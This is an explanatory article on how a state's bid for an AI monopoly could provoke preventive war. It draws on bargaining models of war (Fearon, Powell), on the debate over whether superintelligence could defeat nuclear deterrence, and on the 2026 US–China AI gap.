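# Preventive attack and war provoked by a bid for AI monopoly

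## What a bid for AI monopoly is and why it might provoke attack

A bid for AI monopoly is an effort by a state or bloc of states to become the only holder of AI so advanced that no rival could resist it or catch up. No government has announced a bid in those terms. But AI risk researchers have worried for more than a decade that one could start a war before it succeeded, because rivals who expected to be powerless later would have a reason to attack while they still could. Scholars of international security have recently come to share this worry. Most writing on the subject concerns the United States and China, which lead in AI and both have nuclear weapons.

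The argument runs in five steps.

1. One state sets out to gain a decisive lead in AI.
2. Its rivals come to believe that the lead, once complete, would be permanent.
3. They cannot trust promises about how the leader would use it, because nothing could hold the leader to those promises afterwards (political scientists call this a commitment problem).
4. For the moment they can still disrupt the project, by hacking it, cutting off its supplies or bombing its data centers.
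5. Some of them may therefore act before it is too late, even at the risk of war.

Any of these steps can fail. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) name three conditions under which a state could race for superintelligence without a serious risk of great-power conflict. Its rivals might not grasp what the technology would mean, but the usual case for racing assumes that they do. The state might keep the work secret, which Katzke and Futerman think is probably impossible for a project of the necessary size. Or the rivals might believe they can win the race themselves, which they will do only if the contest is close. This last condition is a problem for anyone planning a monopoly bid, because the leader is safest from attack when it is not clearly going to win.

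### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across most cognitive tasks. A single AGI system could do a company's accounts, draft its contracts and repair its software about as well as the people who do those jobs now. The boundary is blurry. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define AGI as matching the most competent humans, and note that a few researchers think it has already arrived.

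Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would surpass people in science, engineering, strategy and persuasion by the kind of margin chess programs have had over grandmasters for years. The argument about preventive attack depends mainly on superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman focused on it because the benefits of AGI might go to whichever country spread it best through its economy, rather than the one that built it first. In that case other states would have time to keep up.

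Intelligence recursion might carry a project quickly from AGI to superintelligence. This is fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors, possibly very fast. Earlier writers called the burst of progress that might follow an "intelligence explosion". Rendall and his co-authors think the early stages of recursion are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents.

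The holder of an AI monopoly is the only one with advanced AI and can stop everyone else from developing it. This power to stop others distinguishes a monopoly from an ordinary lead, which competitors can close. A state with such a monopoly would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in power large enough to dominate all rivals, including those with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons would give a state little protection if a rival could find and destroy its submarines and missile launchers, or shoot down the missiles it fired. Experts disagree about whether any AI could make this possible.

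A bid for AI monopoly is an attempt to make the world unipolar, with one dominant AI power, rather than multipolar, with several that can check one another. The difference is like that between a town with one large employer and a town with five, where a worker who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere.

A preemptive attack is meant to forestall an assault that the attacker believes is imminent, while a preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Strategists widely accept preemption as legitimate but argue bitterly about prevention. Writers on AI often call both "preemptive". Katzke and Futerman, for instance, use the word for a strike on an unfinished AI project, although the state building it is not about to attack anyone.

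Sabotage is covert or overt interference, short of open war, that delays or disables a rival's AI project. A kinetic strike is a physical attack, for example with missiles or drones.

### How the argument developed

An early version of this argument came from Shulman and Armstrong (2011), in an abstract on arms races and the intelligence explosion. They worried that a state might run an "AI Manhattan Project" to get a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI, then use that AI to accelerate all its other research. Rivals only months behind could end up many generations of technology behind, and the leader might then be able to disarm them safely, even if they had nuclear weapons. They did not think that armed drones and similar weapons would upset the balance between great powers, because a country slightly behind could still deter attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

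Shulman and Armstrong predicted that the response would be more racing, under government control. They also saw why a treaty might not reassure anyone. A country that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might become too strong for later sanctions to matter, whereas states can punish a country that breaks a nuclear arms agreement.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined two nations in an AI race, with one visibly pulling ahead. If the winner takes everything, the nation that is behind may launch a preventive strike out of desperation, and the leader, foreseeing this, may strike preemptively. Bostrom was not sure that either strike would work. A limited attack on an AI project could set off a much larger war, and the host country's precautions might make such an attack infeasible. He also thought that governments had other options, including espionage,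 theft, bribery and threats, and that a powerful state might try to destroy a foreign project if it could not acquire it.

Bostrom drew on the years 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, advocated threatening or launching a nuclear first strike to keep the monopoly. The US government did not follow their advice. This is some evidence that a monopolist can show restraint, though the Soviet government could hardly have relied on American restraint for its survival.

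These ideas took several years to reach government. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by Transformer, traces part of their route through the people behind the Biden administration's October 2022 export controls, which restricted China's access to advanced chips. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, senior officials worried more about AGI, and the idea of a decisive strategic advantage became more influential in Washington's thinking about China.

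In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, used this idea to argue that the United States should win the race to superintelligence. His *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI as soon as 2027, according to Lawfare's summary. In one chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival was at stake. He wanted the United States far enough ahead to negotiate from strength and to give up part of its lead for safety work. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China launching a preventive war first, and could then intimidate Beijing or disarm it with tolerable losses.

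In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but cannot bind it, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that produced the atomic bomb, so the name suggested a monopoly, whether or not the commissioners intended that. A month later, Katzke and Futerman judged that the case for racing had not yet had much influence on American military or industrial policy, which still aimed mainly for a general technological edge over China.

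Their own paper was one of the first full replies. Katzke and Futerman granted the racers' two main premises, that superintelligence would bring decisive military advantage and that states are informed, rational and bent on survival, and asked what a Chinese or Russian government would do if it believed the same things. They concluded that it would see the American project as a threat to its existence. It might then risk a limited attack with cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons, expecting that Washington would not want to respond with all-out nuclear war. They quoted Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who in October 2024 urged a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", and said that such statements give Beijing and Moscow good reason to worry. Their argument should persuade people who already hold both premises. But the paper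 does not defend either one, so a reader who doubts that superintelligence would be decisive has no reason to accept its forecast of conflict.

Other replies followed in 2025. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to deter bids for AI monopoly, a scheme they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In September, RAND published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a set of papers commissioned with Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, whose contributors disagreed about where the danger lay. Miles Brundage warned that unbridled competition invites disaster. Sarah Kreps thought that faster development might help stability by shortening the period in which states don't know how capable their rivals' AI is. The political scientist James Fearon doubted the debate's premise, arguing that nuclear states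 could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

### The position in late 2026

The United States leads China slightly in AI models and by a lot in chips. In January 2026, President Trump said the country was leading China "by a lot". Tuquero (2026) checked the claim for PolitiFact in *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* and found that experts put Chinese models only a few months behind, although the American lead in the quality and quantity of AI chips was commanding. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the gap between the best models has shrunk from 12 to 14 months to roughly two or three. A gap that small does not look permanent, and the Asia Society analysis denies that there is any finish line that would make it permanent. But on Shulman and Armstrong's reasoning, a lead of a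 few months could be decisive if intelligence recursion occurs.

American officials often talk about winning the AI race, but they mean different things by it. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan defined winning commercially, as getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. He said "the metric is market share". A rival can lose that contest and survive. Others have described larger aims. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports that Representative John Moolenaar told a hearing the country must keep "a decisive lead". *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) quotes Trump saying in July 2026 that America's goal must be "to dominate the future" and that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". He repeated in September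 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

US policy has been less consistent than this language suggests. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, allowing Nvidia's powerful H200 chips into China under certain conditions, which would be odd for a government seeking a monopoly. Still, the second step of the argument concerns what rivals believe, and Chinese analysts could judge American aims by the speeches as well as the export rules.

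The sources differ on China's aims, though more in emphasis than in substance. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) rejects the idea that the two countries are racing for the same goal and describes a Chinese strategy built around long-term development. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise says Chinese companies are "playing a different game", even as they rush to build world-class models. According to American Affairs, perhaps the most influential view in China is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose value lies in wide use. Another school expects AGI to come through robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the most cautious reading. It finds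 that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one.

On the public evidence, China is pursuing adoption first and is not visibly making a bid for monopoly. That evidence would not reveal a secret project, and China's aims could change. Rendall and his co-authors warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. Meanwhile, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. A paper from CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, accepts that no major power wants to fall behind and argues for putting AI safety on the agenda of high-level meetings.

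Americans have also begun to apply the argument to the case where China gets ahead. CNAS's recommendations to Washington include running a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

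## Why an expected loss of power can lead to war

A state that expects to lose power has a reason to fight early, but that alone does not explain a war. Both sides know beforehand that war kills people and destroys property, so they should be able to find a settlement that leaves each better off than it could expect to be from fighting, by sharing what the war would have destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that any account of war between rational states must explain why they fail to reach such a settlement.

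### Why a deal should exist

In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that leaves each at least $31.

More generally, let p be state A's chance of winning, and let a and b be the harm war would do to A and B, measured as shares of the prize. Both sides prefer peace under any division that gives A a share between p − a and p + b. This range widens as war becomes more destructive.

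Fearon thought states could fail to reach a deal within this range for two main reasons. They may disagree about who would win, because each knows things about its own forces that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Or they may both like a deal but be unable to trust each other to keep it, which is called the commitment problem.

He also considered prizes that nobody can divide, such as a throne. An AI monopoly looks like one of these. But Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that an indivisible prize doesn't rule out a deal. The two sides could avoid the destruction of a war by drawing lots with the same odds of winning. The loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the prize, though, so this too is a commitment problem.

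### How a coming shift in power breaks the deal

While a rising state is still weak, it can try to prevent an attack by its declining rival by making large concessions and promising more later. But once it is stronger, it can demand better terms that the rival will have to accept, and no court or police force can make it keep its earlier promise. The rival can foresee this, so it counts only the concessions it gets today and whatever it could still extract by force later. If these add up to less than it expects from a war today, it attacks.

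Fearon illustrated this with Germany in 1914. German leaders feared that Russia's army would keep growing and that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, endangering Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but the promise would not have been credible, because Russia would have had little reason to keep it once Austria-Hungary could no longer resist. Fearon thought this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but did not cause the war by itself.

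In Fearon's account, a declining state may attack because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be attacked. It need not think the rising state is unusually greedy, since almost any government would use a stronger bargaining position. A state that is behind in AI could therefore have a motive to attack if it expected the leader to be able to dictate terms on trade, territory and weapons from then on, even if it was sure the leader would never invade.

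### The condition in symbols

The following version of Fearon's model makes these points exact. Two states dispute a prize that yields a benefit of 1 every period, forever. The declining state would win a war today with probability p. From next period on, that probability is p − D. A benefit next period is worth d times as much as the same benefit now, where d is between 0 and 1, so the prize is worth 1/(1 − d) today. War costs the declining state c whenever it fights, and the winner keeps the prize for good.

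The declining state attacks today if

p/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d × max[0, (p − D)/(1 − d) − c]

The left side is the value of war now to the declining state. The right side is the best peace the rising state can credibly offer. The rising state can hand over all of today's benefit, which is 1, but from next period on it will concede only what its weakened rival could get by fighting then, or nothing if the rival would no longer gain by fighting. Both states know all these values, so neither is making a mistake.

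If d = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the whole prize is worth 10 and war today is worth 5 − c.

Suppose first that the chance of winning will fall by 5 percentage points (D = 0.05). The best peace is then worth more than war now, whatever the value of c. War next period would be worth 4.5 − c. If c is below 4.5, the best peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × (4.5 − c), or 5.05 − 0.9c, which is always more than the 5 − c from war now. If c is 4.5 or more, peace is worth 1 and war now is worth at most 0.5.

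With a 40-point fall in the chance (D = 0.4), war next period would be worth only 1 − c. If c is at least 1, the declining state can expect nothing after today, so peace is worth 1 and war now is better than peace whenever c is below 4. War now is also better if c is less than 1. The state would therefore accept losses of up to 40 percent of the prize's total value to fight now.

| Fall in the chance of winning | Costs of war at which attack pays |
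|---|---|
| 5 points | none |
| 7 points | below 1.3 |
| 8 points | below 2.2 |
| 10 points | below 4 |
| 40 points | below 4 |

War is wasteful in the 40-point case. If each side loses 2 by fighting, each can expect a net 3 from war. A permanent equal split would give each side 5, but they fight because neither can make the split last.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the same 40-point fall came in eight steps of 5 points, one per period, the declining state would not gain from war at any step, because the rising state could make a new concession each time. Powell's main result is that a peaceful deal fails when the shift in power within one period is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting.

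The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. In Powell's version of the model, the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps the gains from avoiding war later, and war does lasting damage to the prize. With the same patience and odds as in the version above, and a war that destroys a fifth of the prize, the declining state would be better off attacking only if its chance of winning were going to fall by more than 33 percentage points in one period. In the version above, the figure is about 7 points for a war that does the declining state as much harm. Large, fast shifts in power are dangerous in both models, but neither can be used to work out how large a lead in AI would have to be to make attack worthwhile.

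### What nuclear retaliation does to the cost

Nuclear weapons reduce the motive to attack mainly by raising c, the cost of war. In the 40-point example, a cost of 4 or more removes that motive. A cost of 9 or more removes it even for a state that is certain to win, because winning a prize worth 10 would then leave it with at most 1, and peace brings at least that much. If an attack were sure to bring nuclear retaliation on major cities, c would be far above the level needed to remove the motive for almost any prize.

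A state might still attack if it thought retaliation was unlikely. Suppose a nuclear exchange would bring losses of 30, three times the value of the prize. A 10 percent chance of setting one off adds 3 to the expected losses from an attack, which keeps the total below 4 if the other losses are small. A 20 percent chance adds 6, so the attack is not worthwhile. Katzke and Futerman suggested that China or Russia might take this sort of gamble with a limited attack. The calculation treats a small chance of annihilation like a certain loss of the same average size, and most governments would probably be more cautious.

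Fearon defined the cost of war relative to the value of winning, so the same destruction counts for less when the prize is larger. His formula also assumes that the worst peace is worth zero, with the loser getting none of the prize but surviving. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a worse case, in which a government fears that the leader will use AI to end its existence as a state. If the declining state in the 40-point example expected a further loss of 5 next period, it would accept a war costing up to 8.5 instead of 4. Nuclear deterrence is therefore weakest against the states most convinced that an AI monopoly would destroy them.

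### When the rising state chooses to rise

In the model so far, power shifts on its own, as it might when one economy grows faster than another. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, pointed out that most large, rapid shifts come from a decision to invest in military power. A new weapon usually takes years to develop. If rivals can see the investment, they can threaten to attack before the weapon is ready, and a state that believes the threat won't invest. Debs and Monteiro showed that this threat of preventive war keeps the peace when the investment is perfectly transparent.

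A state that thinks it can develop a weapon in secret may try to present its rivals with a finished one. The rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence, and may end up attacking a state that isn't building a weapon. Debs and Monteiro apply this argument to the Iraq War of 2003, when the United States invaded to stop a nuclear programme that turned out not to exist. The political scientist David Lake disputed this reading on the blog Duck of Minerva, objecting that the Bush administration had no doubt that Iraq was developing nuclear weapons. If he is right, the United States went to war because it was certain of something false, which is harder to explain with a model that assumes states are rational.

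In *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Kocher used the theory to argue that the United States was unlikely to fight a preventive war against China. China had acquired nuclear weapons in 1964, and a state can cross that threshold only once. He thought the main remaining way for China to gain power rapidly was to build a navy able to project power around the world, but this would take decades to produce results and would be easy to observe.

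AI might be another route, and it fits his reassuring conditions less well. Large data centers are hard to hide, but the same building can train a commercial chatbot or a military system. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI as they do planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Intelligence recursion could also shorten the delay between investing in AI and gaining power from it, leaving rivals little time to notice and respond.

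Private companies make most of the investment in AI, often for commercial reasons, so a threat aimed at a government may not deter them. Rival states may not distinguish much between a company and its government. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as a sign of American state power. A rival state could therefore see a commercial project as a bid for monopoly.

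### Doubts about whether the shift will come

The formula assumes that the fall in power is certain. Patell and Guest write that rivals might doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is about to get one, that it would want to use the advantage to destroy them, or that the advantage would last.

If the fall in the 40-point example (with c = 2) is possible but not certain, the declining state does better by attacking when the chance of the fall is above roughly 26 percent. This assumes that if the fall doesn't happen, the state can still get its present war value of 3 next period. A government could therefore think each step of the argument for attacking likely and still not be confident enough in the whole to attack. If it gave each of Patell and Guest's four propositions a 70 percent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, it would put the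 chance of all four at 24 percent, just below the threshold.

In formal models, uncertainty about future shifts in power can make war either less or more likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that must estimate these shifts from past and present capabilities. It finds that commitment problems still cause war, but that the usual models overpredict it because they assume states know what is coming. Past capabilities are a poor guide to an AI monopoly, because the fear is that AI progress will suddenly speed up. *Preventive war and sovereign debt*, which adds a bond market to the bargaining model, finds that less probable but more extreme shifts are the most dangerous. An AI monopoly is an extreme shift, and many governments may think it improbable.

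More information would not always make war less likely. In Powell's example, the British government was unsure for years before the Second World War how much Hitler wanted, and it made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, it grew surer that he could not be satisfied on terms it would accept, and it became more willing to fight. Kreps hopes that faster AI development would make relations more stable by making capabilities clearer, but this depends on what rivals would see. Clear evidence of a small lead would calm them, but evidence that intelligence recursion was under way in only one country could alarm them.

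### Attacks that only buy time

In Fearon's model, the winner of a war keeps the prize forever. An attack on an AI project might only delay it, since the leader could rebuild, and a delay is worth much less. Suppose a state holds half the prize now and will hold none from next period on unless it attacks. With d = 0.9, stopping the rival's project for good would be worth 4.5, while delaying it by three periods would be worth only about 1.2.

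A state that would not start a war to stay equal with a rival for three more periods might still use a less drastic method, such as a cyberattack, and might repeat it when the delay ran out. A delay is worth more to a state that is close behind, because it could use the time to catch up. A state far behind gains little from a short delay unless it can use the time to secure a treaty or some other lasting protection.

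### Attacks by the leader

The leader can also have a preventive motive if it expects its rival to catch up, because it is then a declining state. Suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning a war now, but only a 50 percent chance next period. With d = 0.9, war now is worth 9 − c to the leader, and it does better by attacking whenever c is below 8. The weaker state in the earlier example, which had an even chance of winning, would attack only if c were below 4. The leader's motive is stronger because it is more likely to win.

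Powell describes a related reason to strike that does not depend on a rapid shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may come to think that a single war would be cheaper. President Eisenhower considered this in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote that paying for deterrence indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into a form of dictatorship. A state trying to hold an AI monopoly could face the same choice if it had to keep suppressing foreign projects.

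The leader may also strike preemptively if it expects its rival to attack. In the example of two states dividing $100, suppose that whichever attacks first wins 80 percent of the time. Attacking first is then worth $60 to each state, and no split of $100 gives both of them $60. Fearon compared this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace but can't trust the other not to shoot first. He doubted that the advantage of striking first often causes war by itself, and noted that even in July 1914 leaders did not reason this way. He thought this advantage was more likely to reduce the number of workable deals, making other disputes harder to settle.

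### What the model leaves out

Misperception is the most important omission for AI. In the $100 example, if each side were certain it would win, each would expect $80 from war and no deal could satisfy both. Fearon gives the example of Russia and Japan in 1904, when Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if his side attacked at once. The Japanese knew more about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims, and Japan might have lost its advantage if it had proved those claims by explaining its plans.

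Cyberattacks create the same difficulty. A state that has secretly broken into a rival's military networks cannot prove it without giving the rival a chance to fix them. Rendall and his co-authors warn that two states could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning, with one unaware that its systems were already compromised.

Domestic politics can also push a government towards war. Fearon set aside cases where leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he thought such cases important in practice. Powell shows that a government may fight even when peace is better for the country, if winning would improve its own chances of staying in power. A leader who lost an AI race could be removed from office long before the country lost its independence.

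The formula accounts for norms only through c, which can include the allies and trade a state may lose if it launches an unprovoked attack. But some leaders may refuse to start a war they think is wrong, whatever it would gain them, and the formula does not describe their decision.

Even a better model would not predict particular wars well. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a given war broke out to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. States have often faced a rising rival without attacking it. A preventive motive makes war over AI more likely, but the chance could still be low.

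## How large and lasting an AI lead would have to be

A declining state has a strong reason to attack only if its power is about to fall far and fast. Nuclear weapons protect China and Russia from conquest, so an AI lead would threaten their survival mainly if it made those weapons useless. The lead would also have to last long enough for its holder to exploit it.

### Two tiers of dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of military advantage that AI might give a state. With "subnuclear dominance", the state could project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but their nuclear deterrents would still work. A "strategic monopoly" would also let it overturn the nuclear balance, leaving its rivals at its mercy.

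The paper's examples for the lower level are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, devices that emit damaging electromagnetic pulses, and better drones. Its examples for the higher level are sensors that expose submarines by making the ocean "transparent", ways of pinpointing every mobile missile launcher, and a missile defence that stops any missiles that survive a first strike. The paper also includes weapons nobody has thought of yet, since superintelligence could speed up all military research. It presents all of these as possibilities and does not forecast them.

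A rival whose nuclear deterrent survived the leader's AI advantage might lose trade, influence or a war over Taiwan, but it could still destroy some of the leader's cities if the leader tried to conquer it. It would therefore have much less reason to risk a war than a state about to lose its deterrent. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, likewise argues that the winner of the race will not "rule the world" if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, but that countries will take large risks to preserve their ability to retaliate if it doesn't.

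### Why nuclear deterrence might survive

In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his essay in the 2025 RAND collection, James Fearon argues that AI at any level, from current models to superintelligence, is unlikely to give anyone a strategic monopoly.

Before nuclear weapons, an attacker had to defeat a country's army to inflict the most harm on its population, so a country's safety depended on its armed forces and the economy behind them. A nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without winning a battle. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and 7 percent of America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and American pressure has not stopped it from developing more. Fearon infers that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let one nuclear state conquer another. He compares a crisis between nuclear states to an auction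 in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

To escape this, an AI leader would have to destroy its rival's weapons before launch, stop them in flight, or block the launch order. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who have written on AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs*, discussed all three options in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours and broadly agree with Fearon.

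Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes. But the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to destroy every one. If it had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of twelve submarines, there would be about an 11 percent chance that at least one survived.

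Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks. AI is well suited to searching satellite images for them, and narrowing down their locations would let an attacker bombard a smaller area with fewer warheads. The defender could respond with netting over roads, decoy trucks and faster launchers, none of which requires advanced AI.

Fearon objects more broadly that nobody could test a disarming strike. Thousands of machines, programs and people would have to work together on the first attempt, and any simulation would rest on guesses about what the defender is hiding. A superintelligence might produce a better plan, but its owner still could not reliably estimate the chance of success. Fearon cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that combining all the sensor data may be beyond any computer.

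AI might also help the defender hide. Hendrycks and colleagues list a "fog of war machine", which would generate elaborate deceptions, among the threats to deterrence. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist thinks such a machine could instead preserve deterrence, because an attacker that cannot trust its picture of the battlefield cannot count on finding every weapon.

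Missile defences have to intercept warheads that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrive within half an hour, among decoys that often cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb delivered another way. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, and Fearon thinks a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance, the way criminals smuggle drugs.

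The effect of cyberattacks on command networks is harder to judge because much about these networks is secret. States can isolate them more strictly from other networks, run several systems on different software, and put command posts in bunkers as deep as 700 metres. Fearon notes that a cyberattack would probably disable a network only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. A state might also be able to retaliate without the network. British submarines, for example, carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

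Fearon also argues that no intelligence, however great, could break the laws of physics or predict a coin toss that a general makes in private or whether a war will happen in three years. His one exception is AI that could brainwash a country's leaders or officers, for which he has no answer. But he thinks that people who grant AI every imaginable power are committed to more than they intend. If they were right, it would be rational to destroy all AI research everywhere, and racing would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with the result.

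### How sure an attacker would have to be

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show how much certainty a first strike needs. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys all the enemy's weapons, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of making the attempt. Striking pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

With I = 1 and D = 100, the prize must be worth more than 102 if the strike has an even chance of success. At a 90 percent chance, the threshold drops to about 12, and at 99 percent to about 2. Better AI could therefore weaken deterrence a good deal without making success certain, provided the attacker believed the estimated odds. But according to Fearon's point about testing, the attacker would have little reason to believe them.

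The same paper assumes that AGI, by contrast, would give the leader absolute domination, so the loser could not retaliate and coming second would be worth almost nothing. If Fearon is right, this assumption fails for nuclear states, and fear of retaliation should restrain the winner of an AI race as it restrained the Cold War powers.

### Why deterrence might fail

Countermeasures take time and money, and a state far behind in AI might run short of both. Pimpale (2026) argues this in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* by comparing what each side must spend to counter the other's weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. But if AI did most of the engineering for one side only, that side might build interceptors for $100,000 while its rival's missiles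 still cost $1 million. The rival could no longer protect itself by building more missiles.

Pimpale imagines radar and laser satellites searching the oceans for submarines, underwater drones following each one found, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads. He estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, which would weaken leaders' moral reluctance to order one.

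His example needs a larger fall in costs than he forecasts. He thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, but the interceptor in the example becomes a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor's price down to the missile's, and the defender could still add cheap decoys.

Even a tenfold cut in costs looks difficult. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, the direct cost of what they sell, including materials and physical labour, makes up 31 to 51 percent of spending. If AI made all their research and administration free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. The rest of the cut would have to come from cheaper production, which Pimpale argues is possible because engineering and testing also account for much of the price of components.

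The speed of AI progress may matter more than costs. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect each side to keep countering the other's moves, as in the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, but it was never good enough for a disarming strike. Lalwani accepts that very rapid AI progress could leave a defender too little time to respond. But the attacker would also need time to build and launch its satellites and interceptors, and its rival would probably see the launches.

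Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful that anyone can tell whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. They suggest that people trying to work this out may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to be certain that Fearon is right, but it is not evidence that a disarming strike would work. Fearon's argument is most convincing if AI progress leaves states several years to adapt.

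### How fast a small lead could grow

Intelligence recursion is the main reason to think a lead of months could become a lead of many years. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. They do not assume this would make progress a million times faster, but they point out that even a tenfold speedup, which is an assumed figure rather than a measured one, would fit a decade of AI development into one year.

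Suppose the leader starts a recursion of this speed while its rival is seven months behind and still working at today's pace. By the time the rival reaches the same starting point, the leader will have made 70 months of progress, almost six years' worth. If the rival then starts its own recursion at the same speed, the gap will stop growing.

Some people expect the gap to keep growing because better AI is also better at improving AI, so whoever automates research first will pull further ahead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". In *Situational Awareness*, for example, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. But even if progress keeps accelerating, a rival that follows the same path will reach each stage seven months after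 the leader. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to use those months to stop its rival, by threats or by force.

A tenfold speedup would also require almost complete automation. If a tenth of the work still took as long as before, research could not become more than ten times faster, however quickly AI did the rest. A company could therefore hand most of its programming to AI and still have to wait for experiments, chips and human decisions. Supporters of the dominance doctrine reply that AI could design better chips too, but someone would still have to manufacture them.

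### How large the gap is now

On an index of capabilities compiled by Epoch AI, a research group, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed", that the top American model was only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026, and that the lead had changed hands several times since early 2025. The two sources probably differ because they measure performance differently. A small difference in scores can also represent several months of progress.

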